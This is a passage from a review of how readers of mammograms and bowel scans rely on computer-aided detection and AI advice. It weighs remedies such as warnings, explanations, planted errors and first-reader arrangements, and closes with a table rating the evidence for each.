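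The experiments had no group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference may have come from telling the other students to use the prompts. The accuracy of the warning also differed between the two experiments. Based on the numbers in the design, 57% of the prompts were true when cancers were common, but only 20% were true when cancers were rare.

Telling people the machine's actual weakness might be more useful than ordering them to ignore the machine. The students in Dixon's experiment knew about their aid's weakness and caught nearly all the failures it missed, but the experiment had no group that used the same aid without a warning.

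### Explaining the machine's advice

An explanation gives people something to check, which should help them reject a false prompt, but a wrong answer can also come with a convincing explanation. Liu and Gao cite one study in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and another in which explanations reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

Signal detection theory can explain the difference. An explanation that points to a line of code the user can inspect may help the user tell right advice from wrong. But if an explanation is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, it only makes the user more willing to agree, so the user dismisses fewer true prompts and accepts more false ones.

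Language models could make this problem worse because their answers can sound more certain than is justified. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Beck's experiment with online workers showed that the work involved in disagreeing matters too. Doctors might accept more wrong advice from an AI if their hospital asks them to justify every disagreement with it but no agreements.

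### Planting errors in the workload

Since a good detector rarely misses a cancer, readers have few chances to learn what its mistakes look like. Flight simulators address a similar problem by giving pilots far more mechanical failures than they would meet in the air. Alberdi and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of wrong prompts during training and, more controversially, adding fictitious cases with wrong prompts to readers' ordinary work.

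Suppose a reader sees 5,000 mammograms a year, 25 of them with cancer, and the software misses 10% of the cancers. The reader will see only two or three cancers a year that the software missed. If the clinic plants 20 more, one for every 250 mammograms, the reader will see about nine times as many. The clinic can also give feedback on the planted cases immediately, without waiting for a missed cancer to grow.

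Planting wrong prompts in ordinary screening would be practical, since Evans and colleagues added cancers to a hospital's ordinary screening to measure misses. But using them as a remedy is still largely a proposal. Feedback during an earlier chest X-ray study didn't reduce dismissals of correct marks. Planted cancers without marks could also make readers recall more healthy women, and planted false marks could make them dismiss more true ones. A clinic would need to plant both kinds of error in sensible proportions and measure how readers' decisions on real patients changed.

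### Looking only where the machine has marked

In the *first-reader* arrangement, which Summers and colleagues used in their experiment, the radiologist examines only the places the software has marked. This could save a lot of time on a long bowel scan, but the radiologist has almost no chance of finding a polyp that the software missed.

By a rough calculation, radiologists using CAD as a first reader might find no more polyps than they would without it. The software in Halligan's trial marked 71% of polyps of 6 mm or more. If radiologists recognised 71% of the marked polyps, as they did with double marks in the other experiment, they would find only 51% of all the polyps. Halligan's radiologists found 51% without software and 60% with second reading. For first-reader CAD to reach 60%, the software would have to mark about 84% of the polyps. These figures are only illustrative because the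 two studies used different polyps and radiologists. Näppi's editorial advised against first-reader CAD because it could harm readers' performance.

AI can also be the first of two readers in breast screening, but the second reader still examines the whole mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did. The AI matched human sensitivity but had lower specificity at the chosen threshold. The odds that the final decision corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. The second readers were apparently more willing to overrule the AI than a colleague, though they also dismissed a few of its correct findings.

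| Remedy | Error it should reduce | Error or cost at risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search before prompts | Missed unprompted targets | Rushed first search; longer reading time | Moderate: radiologists with older bowel software, and students |
| Recorded judgement before advice | Dropped findings; accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Some support for AI advice; little direct evidence for prompts |
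| Instruction to disregard silence | Missed unprompted targets | More false alarms | Weak |
| Fewer false marks | Dismissed true prompts | More unprompted targets, if designers raise the threshold | Weak for dismissals; better for omissions |
| Marks on both bowel scans | Dismissed true prompts | Accepted false prompts, if software also double-marks harmless places | One randomised study with four radiologists |
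| Graded or resized marks | Dismissed true prompts with strong marks | Accepted strong false prompts; dismissed weak true ones | Weak: an association with size, and no clear gain from showing numbers |
| Strong warning about mistakes | Accepted false prompts | Dismissed true prompts on faint targets | Two small experiments with students |
| Explanations | Accepted false prompts that are easy to check | Accepted false prompts that are hard to check | Mixed |
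| Planted errors | Missed unprompted targets or accepted false prompts, depending on the planted error | More false alarms or dismissed true prompts | Largely a proposal |
| First-reader arrangement | None; it saves time | Nearly all unprompted targets missed | No good evidence that it is safe |
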